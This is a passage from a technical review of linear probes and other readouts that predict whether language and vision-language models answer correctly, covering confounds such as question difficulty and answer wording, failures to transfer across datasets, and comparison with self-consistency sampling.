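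The probe improved accuracy by less than the 40% gap might suggest. When the models generated answers by taking the most probable word at each step, they were right 21.2% of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest overall probability from the 1,000 samples raised accuracy to 22.3%, and choosing the one with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe's choice was right 32.0% of the time, which means that much of the knowledge the probe detected concerned answers the models almost never generated. A monitor that judges only the answer a model has given could not use that knowledge.

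## Question difficulty and benchmark artifacts as rival explanations

A probe that predicts errors better than the model's own confidence does may have learned only which questions are hard, which topics the model does poorly on, or what wording is typical of a benchmark's wrong answers. Its warnings can still be useful, but someone who looked only at the text might be able to give the same ones. Its success would not show that hidden states differ between right and wrong answers to the same question.

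### How difficulty alone produces a high AUROC

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. A readout scores every easy question 1 and every hard question 0, whatever the model answers. Pairing each of the 120 right answers with each of the 80 wrong ones gives 9,600 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 6,300 pairs, lower in 300, and the same in 3,000. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.81. Within either group of questions, it is 0.5.

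Other shortcuts can raise the score in similar ways, and each needs its own control.

| What may explain the score | Control |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question | Compute the AUROC within each difficulty level, or compare right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Length of the prompt | Subtract from each entry of the hidden state the part that length predicts |
| Topic or wording | Train a classifier on the text alone and measure what hidden states add |
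| Leaks between training and test data | Keep related examples on the same side of the split, and retrain the probe on shuffled labels |
| A lucky choice of layer | Choose the layer without using the test data |

A probe trained on shuffled labels should have an AUROC near 0.5 on new data, and a clearly higher value suggests a flaw in the procedure. Passing this test does not rule out question difficulty as an explanation, because shuffling also breaks the link between difficulty and the labels. Shuffling only among questions of equal difficulty would preserve that link, and the resulting AUROC would show how well a probe can predict correctness from difficulty alone.

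### A task that separates reading facts from using them

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) tests vision-language models on puzzles with controllable difficulty. Each image shows two, four, six or eight cards. Each card lists an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and compatible items. The model must select three items (or two, if there are only two cards) that stay within a cost and weight budget, follow rules about colour and type, and are all compatible with each other. Exactly one selection is valid. There are 400 puzzles for each number of cards, and each puzzle also has a text version.

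Accuracy fell steeply as the number of cards grew. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B when it saw the cards as an image.

| Cards | Possible selections | Solved by random choice | Solved by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 99.75% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 53.00% |
| 6 | 20 | 5% | 18.00% |
| 8 | 56 | 1.8% | 5.75% |

The number of cards alone predicts this model's success with an AUROC of 0.90 across the 1,600 puzzles. A probe trained on all the puzzles together could therefore score very well even if it had learned only the number of cards.

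Misreading cards was not the main reason the model failed. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read all 8,000 cards correctly when it saw them one at a time. When it saw eight cards together, it answered every question about individual cards correctly in 362 of the 400 puzzles, but it solved only 21 of those 362. Dai and colleagues call this difference an integration gap. The questions about cards were asked in separate runs, so correct answers do not prove that every fact was available to the model while it was choosing cards. Finding the right cards was not the main obstacle either, since the model returned the correct three in 85.25% of eight-card puzzles when the prompt described each one.

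Larger models did better, but the gap remained. Gemma-3-27B read every isolated card correctly and solved 19.75% of the eight-card puzzles from images and 33.5% from text.

The researchers also tested each group of rules alone to see which rules caused trouble. The last column gives the range for four models with eight cards.

| Rules in force | Average number of valid selections, out of 56 | Solved by random choice | Solved by the models |
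|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 36.3 | 65% | 90.25–95.75% |
| Cost and weight | 14.9 | 27% | 37.25–55.75% |
| Compatibility | 3.4 | 6% | 11.75–48.00% |
| All rules | 1 | 1.8% | 6.00–14.25% |

The scores for colour and type are high partly because many selections are acceptable. Success rates can differ because of how the researchers score answers, even when the model reasons equally well.

The same gap appeared when models had to find the lowest-weight path through a network. Four models read every connection correctly in isolation, but with 16 connections they found the right path in only 13.25% to 42.5% of cases.

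Much of the difficulty comes from having to answer immediately. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct first reasoned through the cards and rules, its success on 195 eight-card puzzles rose from 5.64% to 48.21%. In another test, the models only transcribed the cards and a program searched for a valid selection, which raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's success on eight cards from 5.75% to 92.25%.

### Predicting the solution and predicting success

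Dai and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer. A correctness probe predicted whether the answer would be valid. Membership probes, one for each card position, predicted whether the card in that position belonged to the valid selection. They trained and tested both kinds separately for each number of cards, so differences in the number of cards could not help the probes' predictions. The table gives the range of average AUROCs for four models on eight-card puzzles.

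| What the probe predicts | Image | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answer will be valid | 0.521–0.611 | 0.549–0.600 |
| Whether a given card belongs to the solution | 0.685–0.729 | 0.698–0.747 |

The correctness probes had fewer positive examples than the membership probes. With image input, the four models solved only 23 to 50 of the 400 eight-card puzzles, whereas each card belonged to the solution in at least 135. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which solved 23, the standard error of the correctness AUROC is about 0.06, so its value is hard to distinguish from chance. But the shortage of correct answers does not explain the whole difference in AUROC between the two kinds of probe. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 145 of the six-card puzzles in text form, and its AUROCs were still about 0.58 for correctness and 0.87 for membership.

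Correctness was easier to predict with four cards. For Gemma-3-12B with text, the average AUROC was 0.88, but difficulty could explain most of this. The researchers generated the puzzles under four combinations of conflict and distractor settings, and the model's success rates in the four groups were 15%, 55%, 83% and 90%. A readout that predicted correctness from the group alone would have an AUROC of 0.83. Puzzles with the same number of cards therefore still differ in difficulty, and a stricter test would compute the AUROC within each of the four groups.

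The study guards well against choosing a layer that scores well only by chance. In nested cross-validation, the researcher sets aside one part of the data, chooses the layer using only the rest, tests the chosen probe once on the part set aside, and then repeats this with a different part. Dai and colleagues used five outer parts for testing and four inner ones for choosing the layer, and repeated everything with five random seeds. In a separate check with shuffled training labels, average AUROCs were between 0.479 and 0.529, near the 0.5 expected from a sound procedure.

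The study did not compare the correctness probes with the model's confidence or with a classifier given only the puzzle. The membership probes also lack a simple baseline. In puzzles with more than two cards, a card compatible with fewer than two others cannot belong to the solution, so a probe might predict membership partly from the length of the card's compatibility list, even if the hidden state does not represent the solution.

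### Decodable, used and sufficient

As with the late-layer units, a probe may decode information that the model does not use. That information may also not be enough to determine the right answer by itself.

The probes could partly distinguish cards in the solution from the others, but an AUROC of about 0.70 is far too low to solve an eight-card puzzle reliably. If card scores were independent and normally distributed with equal variance inside and outside the solution, the three highest-scoring cards would be the right three in only about 10% of puzzles. That is within the range of 5.75% to 12.5% that the four models solved from images. The probes therefore do not show that the hidden state contained a complete solution that the model failed to output.

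The facts on the cards, by contrast, are sufficient. Across four models, the program found a single solution from 3,137 of the 4,800 transcriptions, and all of these solutions were right. Most of the other transcriptions left out cards.

To test whether hidden states affect the answer, Dai and colleagues used activation patching. They made one card outside the solution look attractive (cheap, light and in the required colour) but left it incompatible with the others, and the valid selection stayed the same. They kept only the cases in which the model solved the original puzzle but failed the altered one.

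While the model worked on an altered puzzle, the researchers replaced its hidden states after one layer, or block, at every position in the prompt. The replacements came from either the original version of the same puzzle (a matched donor) or a different puzzle with another solution (a mismatched donor). Comparing the two shows whether recovery depends on the content of the donor's states. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-VL-3B then gave a valid answer on 99 four-card puzzles. The model's blocks are numbered 0 to 35.

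| Block | Matched donor | Mismatched donor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.96% | 0% |
| 24 | 87.88% | 0% |
| 27 | 3.03% | 2.02% |

The high recovery at block 0 mainly confirms that the procedure works, since replacing every prompt state that early is almost the same as showing the model the original image. The 0% for mismatched donors is below the 25% expected from random choice, probably because the model gives the donor puzzle's answer.

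The sharp drop between blocks 24 and 27 probably marks the depth by which the needed information has passed from the prompt to the answer tokens. It does not mean that the model makes its mistake there. The researchers replaced states only in the prompt, not at the answer tokens, and the answer begins with formatting, so the model names its first item only after writing several tokens. By block 27, attention in earlier blocks has already carried information from the altered prompt to those answer tokens.

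Replacing only some positions shows how the information moves. When the researchers replaced only the image positions at block 0, matched donors had an advantage of 96 percentage points over mismatched donors. Replacing only the text positions there gave no advantage. At block 24, the advantage was 37 points for image positions, 36 for text positions and 88 for both together, so both groups of positions seem to hold information that affects the answer at that block.

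The point in the network where the advantage dropped varied between models. In Gemma-3-4B, the advantage fell from 56 points to about zero between 58% and 61% of the way through the network, while in InternVL3-8B it lasted until about 85%. These figures are less certain because they are based on 34 and 60 puzzles.

The experiment shows that the answer depends on the prompt's hidden states as a whole. Each replacement changes everything in those states, including the facts on the cards, so the experiment does not show that the model uses the particular information the membership probes detect. A more specific test would change only the direction that a membership probe reads for one card and check whether that card enters or leaves the selection.

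### Prompt length and the choice of layer

Prompt length is one of the simplest signs of difficulty, since a long programming task often has more requirements. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether prompt length could explain a probe's success at predicting code correctness. Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempted 444 programming tasks, and 178 of its first attempts passed the automatic tests. The probe used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

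To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted a line that predicts each entry h_j of the hidden state from the number of tokens in the prompt, and kept only the remainder:

remainder_j = h_j − (a_j + b_j · length)

The fit used only the training tasks, so that no information from the test tasks could influence it.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hidden state | 0.881 |
| Hidden state with length removed | 0.842 |
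| Length alone | 0.657 |

Length is not a plausible explanation for the score of 0.842. Subtracting its linear effect could leave nonlinear traces of length in the hidden state, but three nonlinear classifiers given only the length scored no higher than 0.657.

Other differences in difficulty could explain the result. The tasks came in easy, medium and hard tiers, and the study did not report how well the tier alone predicts success. Suppose the tiers were equally large, with success rates of 80%, 35% and 5%, which average to the model's overall rate of 40%. Knowing only the tier would then give an AUROC of 0.85. The study also lacks a baseline for the wording of the task, a comparison with the model's confidence, and a test with shuffled labels. It covers only one model.

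Di Cicco chose among the top eight layers by nested cross-validation. Layer 30 came first in 16 of 50 random splits and layer 29 in 13, so no layer was consistently best. Choosing the layer by its test score would have made little difference here because neighbouring layers performed almost equally well, but it can greatly inflate the result when the signal is weak. If 29 layers contained no information and their measured AUROCs had independent errors of 0.05, the highest AUROC would still average about 0.60. Errors in neighbouring layers are correlated, so the inflation would be smaller in practice.

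The ±0.008 reported for the AUROC of 0.881 covers only variation between random splits of the same 444 tasks. The uncertainty for a new set of 444 tasks would be closer to ±0.035.

### Prompt features in small models

A probe could also predict many errors just by detecting a recent year in the question, because a model usually fails on events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* therefore added obscure questions about earlier events. The model often gets these wrong too, so an early date no longer implies a correct answer.

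The study compared each probe with four classifiers that did not use the hidden state. One used the words of the question, and another used numerical features such as its length. The other two added the subject area and then the expected difficulty of the question's category. Across all questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers. The difference was 3.0 points on questions from before the cutoff and −2.5 points on the obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between test folds of about 3 to 6 points.

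The gain exceeds 3 points for some small models. On two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, the gains were 4.4 and 9.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B, and 24.9 and 21.3 points for Llama 3.2 3B. Llama refuses many questions, and refusals count as incorrect in these figures, so the probe might have been detecting upcoming refusals. When the study excluded refusals, Llama's gains were still 20.8 and 17.7 points.

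The study reported the best of 29 layers without nested selection, so small positive gains can arise by chance, but this bias cannot explain a gain of 20 points. Many questions in the study's own benchmark came from shared templates, so near-duplicates could fall on both sides of a split. The study's baselines did not include the model's confidence.

The meaning of a probe's gain over a text-only baseline depends on how strong the baseline is. The hidden state at the end of a prompt depends only on the prompt and the model's fixed weights, so a powerful enough classifier could in principle recover everything in that state from the text, if only by imitating the model. Beating a simple text classifier therefore shows that the information is easier to extract from the hidden state, not that it is absent from the text.

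Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that even labels computed from a model's hidden states can be predictable from the input text. In earlier experiments, models had learned from a few examples to predict labels derived from their own hidden states, and the researchers who ran them took this as evidence of introspection. Singh and colleagues showed that classifiers given only the input did equally well. When they changed the labels so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, the models' performance moved closer to chance.

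### Comparing two answers to the same question

Comparing a model's right and wrong answers from repeated attempts at the same question holds difficulty, topic and prompt length constant. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made this comparison with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times.

The questions were logic problems with a few facts and rules. The probe used hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning. The test covered only answers that had not stated a conclusion by then. On an initial set of 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far.

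Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions and added six facts about each question to the baseline, including its length, the number of reasoning steps it required, and which option was correct.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

With question features in the baseline, hidden states added only 0.053, and the 95% confidence interval, −0.006 to 0.109, includes zero. But in 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Difficulty therefore explains much of the probe's apparent success across questions, but it cannot explain how the probe distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question.

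The visible text may account for that difference. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens chose the right answer in 75% of the pairs. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one did. The probe was correct in 76% of those pairs and in only 52% of the rest, so it may mainly detect reasoning that is about to end too soon.

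The result has not yet held in other settings. The probe chose the right answer in 57% of 102 pairs on a related model and in 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics problems. Both confidence intervals include 50%.

Kirin also describes several errors in earlier versions of the work. One test was supposed to use only the text before the final answer, but 56% of audited answers had already stated the correct conclusion by then. In the mathematics test, the text ended early if the reference number appeared in it, so the amount of text depended on whether the answer was right. That test also limited answers to 224 tokens, so many labels reflected whether the model ran out of space. Under that limit, 60.6% of answers counted as correct, whereas with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that reached a readable result were correct.

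Related examples had also ended up in both the training and the test data. The same could happen on POPE if a researcher splits the data by question instead of by image. A probe could then learn something about an image from a training question and use it on a test question about the same image.

In a separate experiment, probes ranked finished answers. Random choice would have picked a best answer 28% of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels did so 33% to 42% of the time. Kirin has not found the reason. When probes trained on shuffled labels beat the theoretical chance rate, their result is a better baseline than that rate.

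### Answer wording in hallucination benchmarks

Many hallucination benchmarks supply both a correct and a wrong answer to each question. Pairing the answers removes differences in question difficulty, as in the mean-shift study by Lee and colleagues, but correct and wrong answers may also differ in style. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested how far such style differences could explain published results. They compared 22 detection methods on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B as the main model, and ran a few of the methods on 11 other models.

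The DRIFT study included a control that measures how similar two answers are in vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words. The control uses no hidden states, yet it had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark of supplied answers. The DRIFT probe, which uses the differences between hidden states at four depths, reached 0.96. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.62 when freely generated answers replaced the supplied ones.

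The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is stronger evidence of an artifact than the score of 0.98. The published formula compares a question's wrong answer with its reference answer, which gives one number for the pair and doesn't identify which answer is right. The working version presumably compares each answer with the reference. If so, it has access to the correct answer, and a high score is almost guaranteed. A fairer control would train a classifier on the answers' wording without the reference and test it on new questions.

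The other evidence comes from two datasets that the study describes as freely generated. HaluBench covers questions from several fields. RAGTruth contains responses based on supplied documents, and human experts checked those responses for unsupported claims. The table shows some results for Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is an earlier supervised probe that uses the hidden state at the last token.

| Method | HaluEval | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
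|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 0.98 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.915 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.911 | 0.46 |
| Variance of hidden states across ten samples | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| PRISM, a probe with an added prompt about truth | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most methods perform near chance on freely generated answers and that the two supervised probes are the reliable exceptions on HaluBench. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their table lists 0.78 for the variance method and 0.39 for PRISM. The other methods scored in or near the range expected by chance with 500 responses, roughly 0.44 to 0.56. If 0.78 is correct, however, a method based on hidden states can perform above chance on RAGTruth.

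The contrast on HaluBench is also less clear than the summary suggests. The study describes five methods as near chance there, but four of them have AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.67 in the table. The fifth has 0.31, which would be 0.69 with its scores reversed. The text-similarity control scores about 0.50 on freely generated answers in one of the paper's figures, but 0.77 on HaluBench in the table, so wording could explain a substantial part of the probes' 0.91.

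Even on these two datasets, the probes may not have been classifying the model's own answers. All 12 models in the HaluBench comparison appear to share one set of labels, with exactly 250 responses of each kind. This would be possible only if all the models were given the same stored responses.

The study tested its highest scores against shuffled labels and fixed DRIFT's layers in advance, which avoids picking layers that happen to score well. However, it did not control for difficulty or topic on the freely generated answers. HaluBench combines several fields, and having equal numbers of right and wrong responses overall does not guarantee the same balance within each field. If medical responses were wrong more often than others, for instance, a probe could score higher by recognizing medical text. Computing the AUROC separately for each field would test this.

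## Whether readouts transfer, and how they compare with repeated sampling

A probe that relies on question difficulty or answer wording can do well on one benchmark and fail on others. A deployed monitor always faces this risk because it scores ungraded answers, often to unfamiliar kinds of questions. The main alternative, sampling several answers and checking whether they agree, requires no training but takes more computation.

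### How a fixed direction can fail

A linear probe scores a hidden state as w · h + b, and w and b stay fixed after training. Let δ_new be the mean shift from wrong to correct answers on some new data, and s_new the standard deviation of the scores within each class. If the scores are normally distributed, then:

AUROC on new data = Φ(w · δ_new / (√2 · s_new))

For new questions from the same dataset, δ_new should be close to its value in training. The main risk is that w has fit noise in a small training set.

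A new dataset with the same kind of question can shift all the hidden states together, perhaps because its prompts are longer. If every state shifts by the same vector c, every score changes by w · c, so the ranking stays the same but the old threshold is off by the same amount.

A new kind of task may separate right and wrong answers along a different direction, so that w · δ_new is near zero and w no longer ranks right answers above wrong ones. On a new model, w has no meaning, because each model has its own coordinates and hidden states can differ in length, as LLaVA's and Qwen2-VL's do.

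A small invented example shows how a threshold can fail while the AUROC stays the same.

| | Scores of right answers | Scores of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.30, 0.20 |
| New data | 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 |

In both rows, the right answer scores higher in eight of nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 accepts four of the old answers, three of them right, but rejects all the new ones. Choosing a new threshold would fix this and requires only a modest number of marked answers. If the ranking is lost, the probe needs retraining.

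Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found a real case of this when they repeated an earlier experiment with the SAPLMA probe. The probe was trained on true and false statements built from templates and tested on 245 sentences written by the model OPT-6.7b. The AUROC was 0.77, but accuracy was only 64% at the usual threshold of 0.5. Accuracy rose to 73% with thresholds chosen on separate validation data, and these thresholds averaged 0.89.

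### Probes trained on trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed a mean shift from the hidden states at the end of each TriviaQA question and applied it to five other datasets. They compared it with a text classifier, which used only an embedding of the question from a separate model, and with the confidence each model stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six text models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

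| Test questions | Hidden-state direction | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

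The text classifier did better than the direction on TriviaQA for five of the six models, but it usually did worse on the other factual questions. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain transferable information about what a model knows. However, the direction's advantage is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text gives its lead over the best baseline on birth years as 10 to 22 points, but the table gives 6 to 12. For the 70-billion-parameter model, stated confidence also beat the direction on simple arithmetic, by 0.91 to 0.84.

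The trivia direction was close to chance on GSM8K, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness have different directions. But the trivia direction worked well on simple sums, so the difficulty more likely comes from problems with several steps. Directions trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there, so the hidden states contain information about success on these problems that the trivia direction does not pick up. This is in line with the near-orthogonal directions that other studies found for different tasks.

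Retraining for a new task may not need much data. On TriviaQA, a direction trained on 2,560 labeled answers was as good as one trained on more than 48,000, and even one trained on 160 was usable.

### Hallucination detectors outside their training data

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) found a shortcut in RAGTruth that explains much of detectors' published success on the dataset. RAGTruth combines question answering, summarization and writing text from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses to the structured-data task, and in 52% and 46% of its responses to the other two. A rule that flagged all structured-data responses and no others had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP, a leading detector based on attention and MLP activity.

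They then applied detectors developed on RAGTruth to SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The SAE classifier uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many components, few of them active at once.

| Detector | Reported AUROC on RAGTruth | Reported AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
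| SAE classifier | 0.711 | 0.485 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |

The AUROC reported for logistic regression may reflect a failed threshold rather than a complete loss of ranking ability. It is almost identical to the classifier's recall averaged over the two classes, as it would be if it were computed from yes/no predictions instead of scores. The classifier's average F1 on SQuAD was 0.33, which is what a classifier gets on balanced data by giving every response the same label. SAPLMA and ReDeEP do not show this pattern, so they probably did lose most of their ability to rank responses.

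ReDeEP does not train a probe, but users must tune its settings. On the Dolly dataset, its AUROC was 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. Methods that do not train a probe can therefore also depend on the data used to tune them.

### More realistic statements

The template statements used to train SAPLMA include false ones that are easy to spot, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues made the test harder in two stages. They first replaced the random false values with ones about as plausible to the model as the true value. They then used sentences the model generated in answer to TriviaQA questions, and GPT-4o mini marked each sentence as right or wrong. The table gives SAPLMA's average accuracy at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B.

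| Training statements | Test statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Templates, random false values | Same kind, new topic | 82.8% |
| Templates, random false values | Templates, plausible false values, new topic | 74.5% |
| Templates, plausible false values | Same kind, new topic | 76.9% |
| The model's own answers | Same kind, from a different quiz website | 59.4% |

The probe transferred fairly well to the more plausible statements, since retraining on them added only about 2 points. The probe that scored 59.4% was trained on the model's own answers, so its score does not reflect a failure to transfer from templates. Adjusting the threshold did not help; accuracy was 58.7%.

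Much of this low accuracy probably comes from how Servedio and colleagues selected the questions. They kept only those that the model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts, so a probe could gain nothing by recognizing hard questions. The result suggests that SAPLMA has little ability to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones on the same question, but it provides little evidence of how well a probe would work on an ordinary mix of easy and hard questions.

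### Code in a new language or from a new benchmark

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested both kinds of comparison. Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs and then answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each program was correct. The probe used the hidden state just before this answer, and confidence was the probability of "Yes". The table shows how well each predicted whether a program passed its tests, averaged over Python, C++ and Java.

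| Model and readout | AUROC, same language | AUROC, new language |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 |

Confidence barely changed with the language, while the probes lost most or all of their lead over it.

A drop in AUROC on a new benchmark does not always mean that a probe failed to transfer. A Qwen3-Coder probe trained on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, scored 0.844 on that benchmark and 0.656 on the more practical tasks of BigCodeBench. But a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.688 there, so most of the drop came from BigCodeBench being harder to judge. The BigCodeBench probe scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench, below the 0.815 that confidence reached there.

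Campos and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model's verdict was right. These probes are the closest counterpart to those on POPE, which also judge the model's own yes/no answers. The verdict probes trained on LiveCodeBench had AUROCs of 0.699 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.829 for gpt-oss. On BigCodeBench both fell to 0.48, slightly below chance.

The information that transferred was mostly about the problem. For programs in a new language, AUROCs for program correctness were 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. Such a readout can help decide which problems need testing, but it is poor at choosing between two attempts at the same problem.

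Campos and colleagues used activation patching to find six directions in the hidden state that control the verdict. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe restricted to these directions transferred better to a new language than the ordinary probe, with an AUROC of 0.728 compared with 0.668. But for gpt-oss, the restricted probe did slightly worse.

### Transfer in vision-language models

Few tests have checked whether probes transfer in vision-language models. The main tests from 2026 use small models, mostly with 7 billion parameters or fewer, so there is little evidence about larger models.

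*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors on a version of POPE and tested them on other benchmarks, using LLaVA-1.5-7B. An ordinary hidden-state probe's performance fell by 32.4% on M-HalDetect, which marks errors in long image descriptions. Part of this drop is because M-HalDetect is harder. A probe trained and tested on it reached an AUROC of only 0.77, compared with 0.95 for a probe trained and tested on POPE. The paper's own detector, which compresses the outputs of all the attention heads into 256 numbers, transferred better.

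Scores also fell when Zhang and colleagues rotated, blurred or brightened POPE's images. The hidden-state probe dropped from 0.95 to 0.77, their own detector from 0.97 to 0.89, and output entropy, which needs no training, from 0.77 to 0.53.

*Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) tested an attention-based detector on POPE and on Pascal VOC, a different collection of photographs. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.867 when transferred from POPE to VOC and 0.748 when transferred from VOC to POPE. For InternVL-2.5-4B, the values were 0.826 and 0.755.

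In *HalluWord*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a probe that marks individual hallucinated words. To move it from one model to another, they had to translate the hidden states. They ran the target model's responses through the source model, then fitted a linear map from the target's hidden states to the source's. Fitting this map requires no labels for the target model's errors. They tested the probe in all 30 directions between six models.

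With LLaVA as the source, the probe's AUROC on the other five models was between 0.90 and 0.93. These values are not comparable with AUROCs for whole answers, because words such as "the" are almost never wrong and are easy to rank. F1 varied much more. On GLM-4.6V-Flash it was 42%, compared with 54% for a similar probe trained on that model's own errors. Part of this gap may come from the threshold, which Shi and colleagues set for LLaVA. About 16% of LLaVA's words were hallucinated but only 6% of GLM's, so that threshold may flag too many of GLM's words.

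### Agreement among ten samples

Suppose a model answers a counting question ten times, giving "Four" seven times, "Three" twice and "Five" once. Its self-consistency, the share of samples that match the most common answer, is 0.7, whether or not "Four" is right.

In the VRP study, self-consistency over ten samples correlated much more strongly with correctness (0.43) than attention sharpness did. The table compares the AUROC of self-consistency on POPE with that of the probes.

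| Model | Self-consistency | Best hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.956 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.808 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.793 | 0.971 |

In their June paper, Mann and colleagues call self-consistency the "dominant predictor of truth", but by these figures it beats the probe only for PaliGemma.

When all ten samples agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 92.8%). The papers do not state which model or questions this figure covers, so it is unclear how much it improves on accepting every answer. The improvement would be large for a model with LLaVA's overall accuracy of 67.6%, but small for Qwen2-VL, which already answers 87.4% of POPE correctly.

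The remaining 9.2% are errors that the model repeated every time. Sampling can expose an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. All ten runs start from the same image and question, so they compute the same hidden states up to the first word of the answer. If the model has mistaken a shadow for a dog by that point, the mistake is present in every run.

Mann and colleagues' sampling settings hide even more errors. They used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, so a token that already has 90% is always chosen. Their temperature of 0.7 also raises the probability of the leading answer. If the temperature is applied before the 90% cutoff, as is usual, any yes/no answer that starts above about 82% will come up ten times out of ten.

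LLaVA assigned a probability of 92% to its wrong answer of "Four" baseball players. With these settings, all ten samples would begin with "Four", so self-consistency would be 1. Mann and colleagues nevertheless present such counting errors as cases that sampling can catch, but catching them would require looser settings.

Agreement is also much harder to measure between programs than between short factual answers. Campos and colleagues tested EigenScore, which measures how widely the samples' final hidden states are spread. On LiveCodeBench, its AUROC for predicting which problems Qwen3-Coder would mostly solve was 0.504, compared with 0.877 for the model's average confidence in the same programs. Two correct programs can be written quite differently, so a wide spread does not necessarily mean the model is unsure.

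### Choosing between a probe and sampling

For questions about whether an object is present, Mann and colleagues recommend a hidden-state probe if its AUROC on validation data is at least 0.90, and self-consistency otherwise. This rule selects the better method for all three models on POPE, but it has several weaknesses as a general recommendation.

A fixed cut-off does not account for how well sampling works. If self-consistency has an AUROC of 0.79, a probe with 0.85 is better and uses less compute, yet it would fail the cut-off. Comparing the two methods on the same marked answers would avoid rejecting the better one. The probe's measured AUROC is also imprecise. With 200 validation answers, 25 of them wrong, the standard error is about 0.03, so a probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 could easily have a measured AUROC of 0.85 or 0.95.

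The rule also leaves out output confidence, which requires no extra computation. Extending the rule to VQAv2 would mean switching to ten samples for PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, even though confidence alone predicts correctness well there. Mann and colleagues report no AUROCs for self-consistency on VQAv2 or TextVQA, so it is unclear whether sampling would have done as well.

The most serious problem is that validation data from the same benchmark cannot reveal a failure to transfer. The verdict probe for gpt-oss had an AUROC of 0.829 on LiveCodeBench but was useless on BigCodeBench. The validation answers therefore have to come from the setting where the monitor will run, and someone has to grade new ones when that setting changes.

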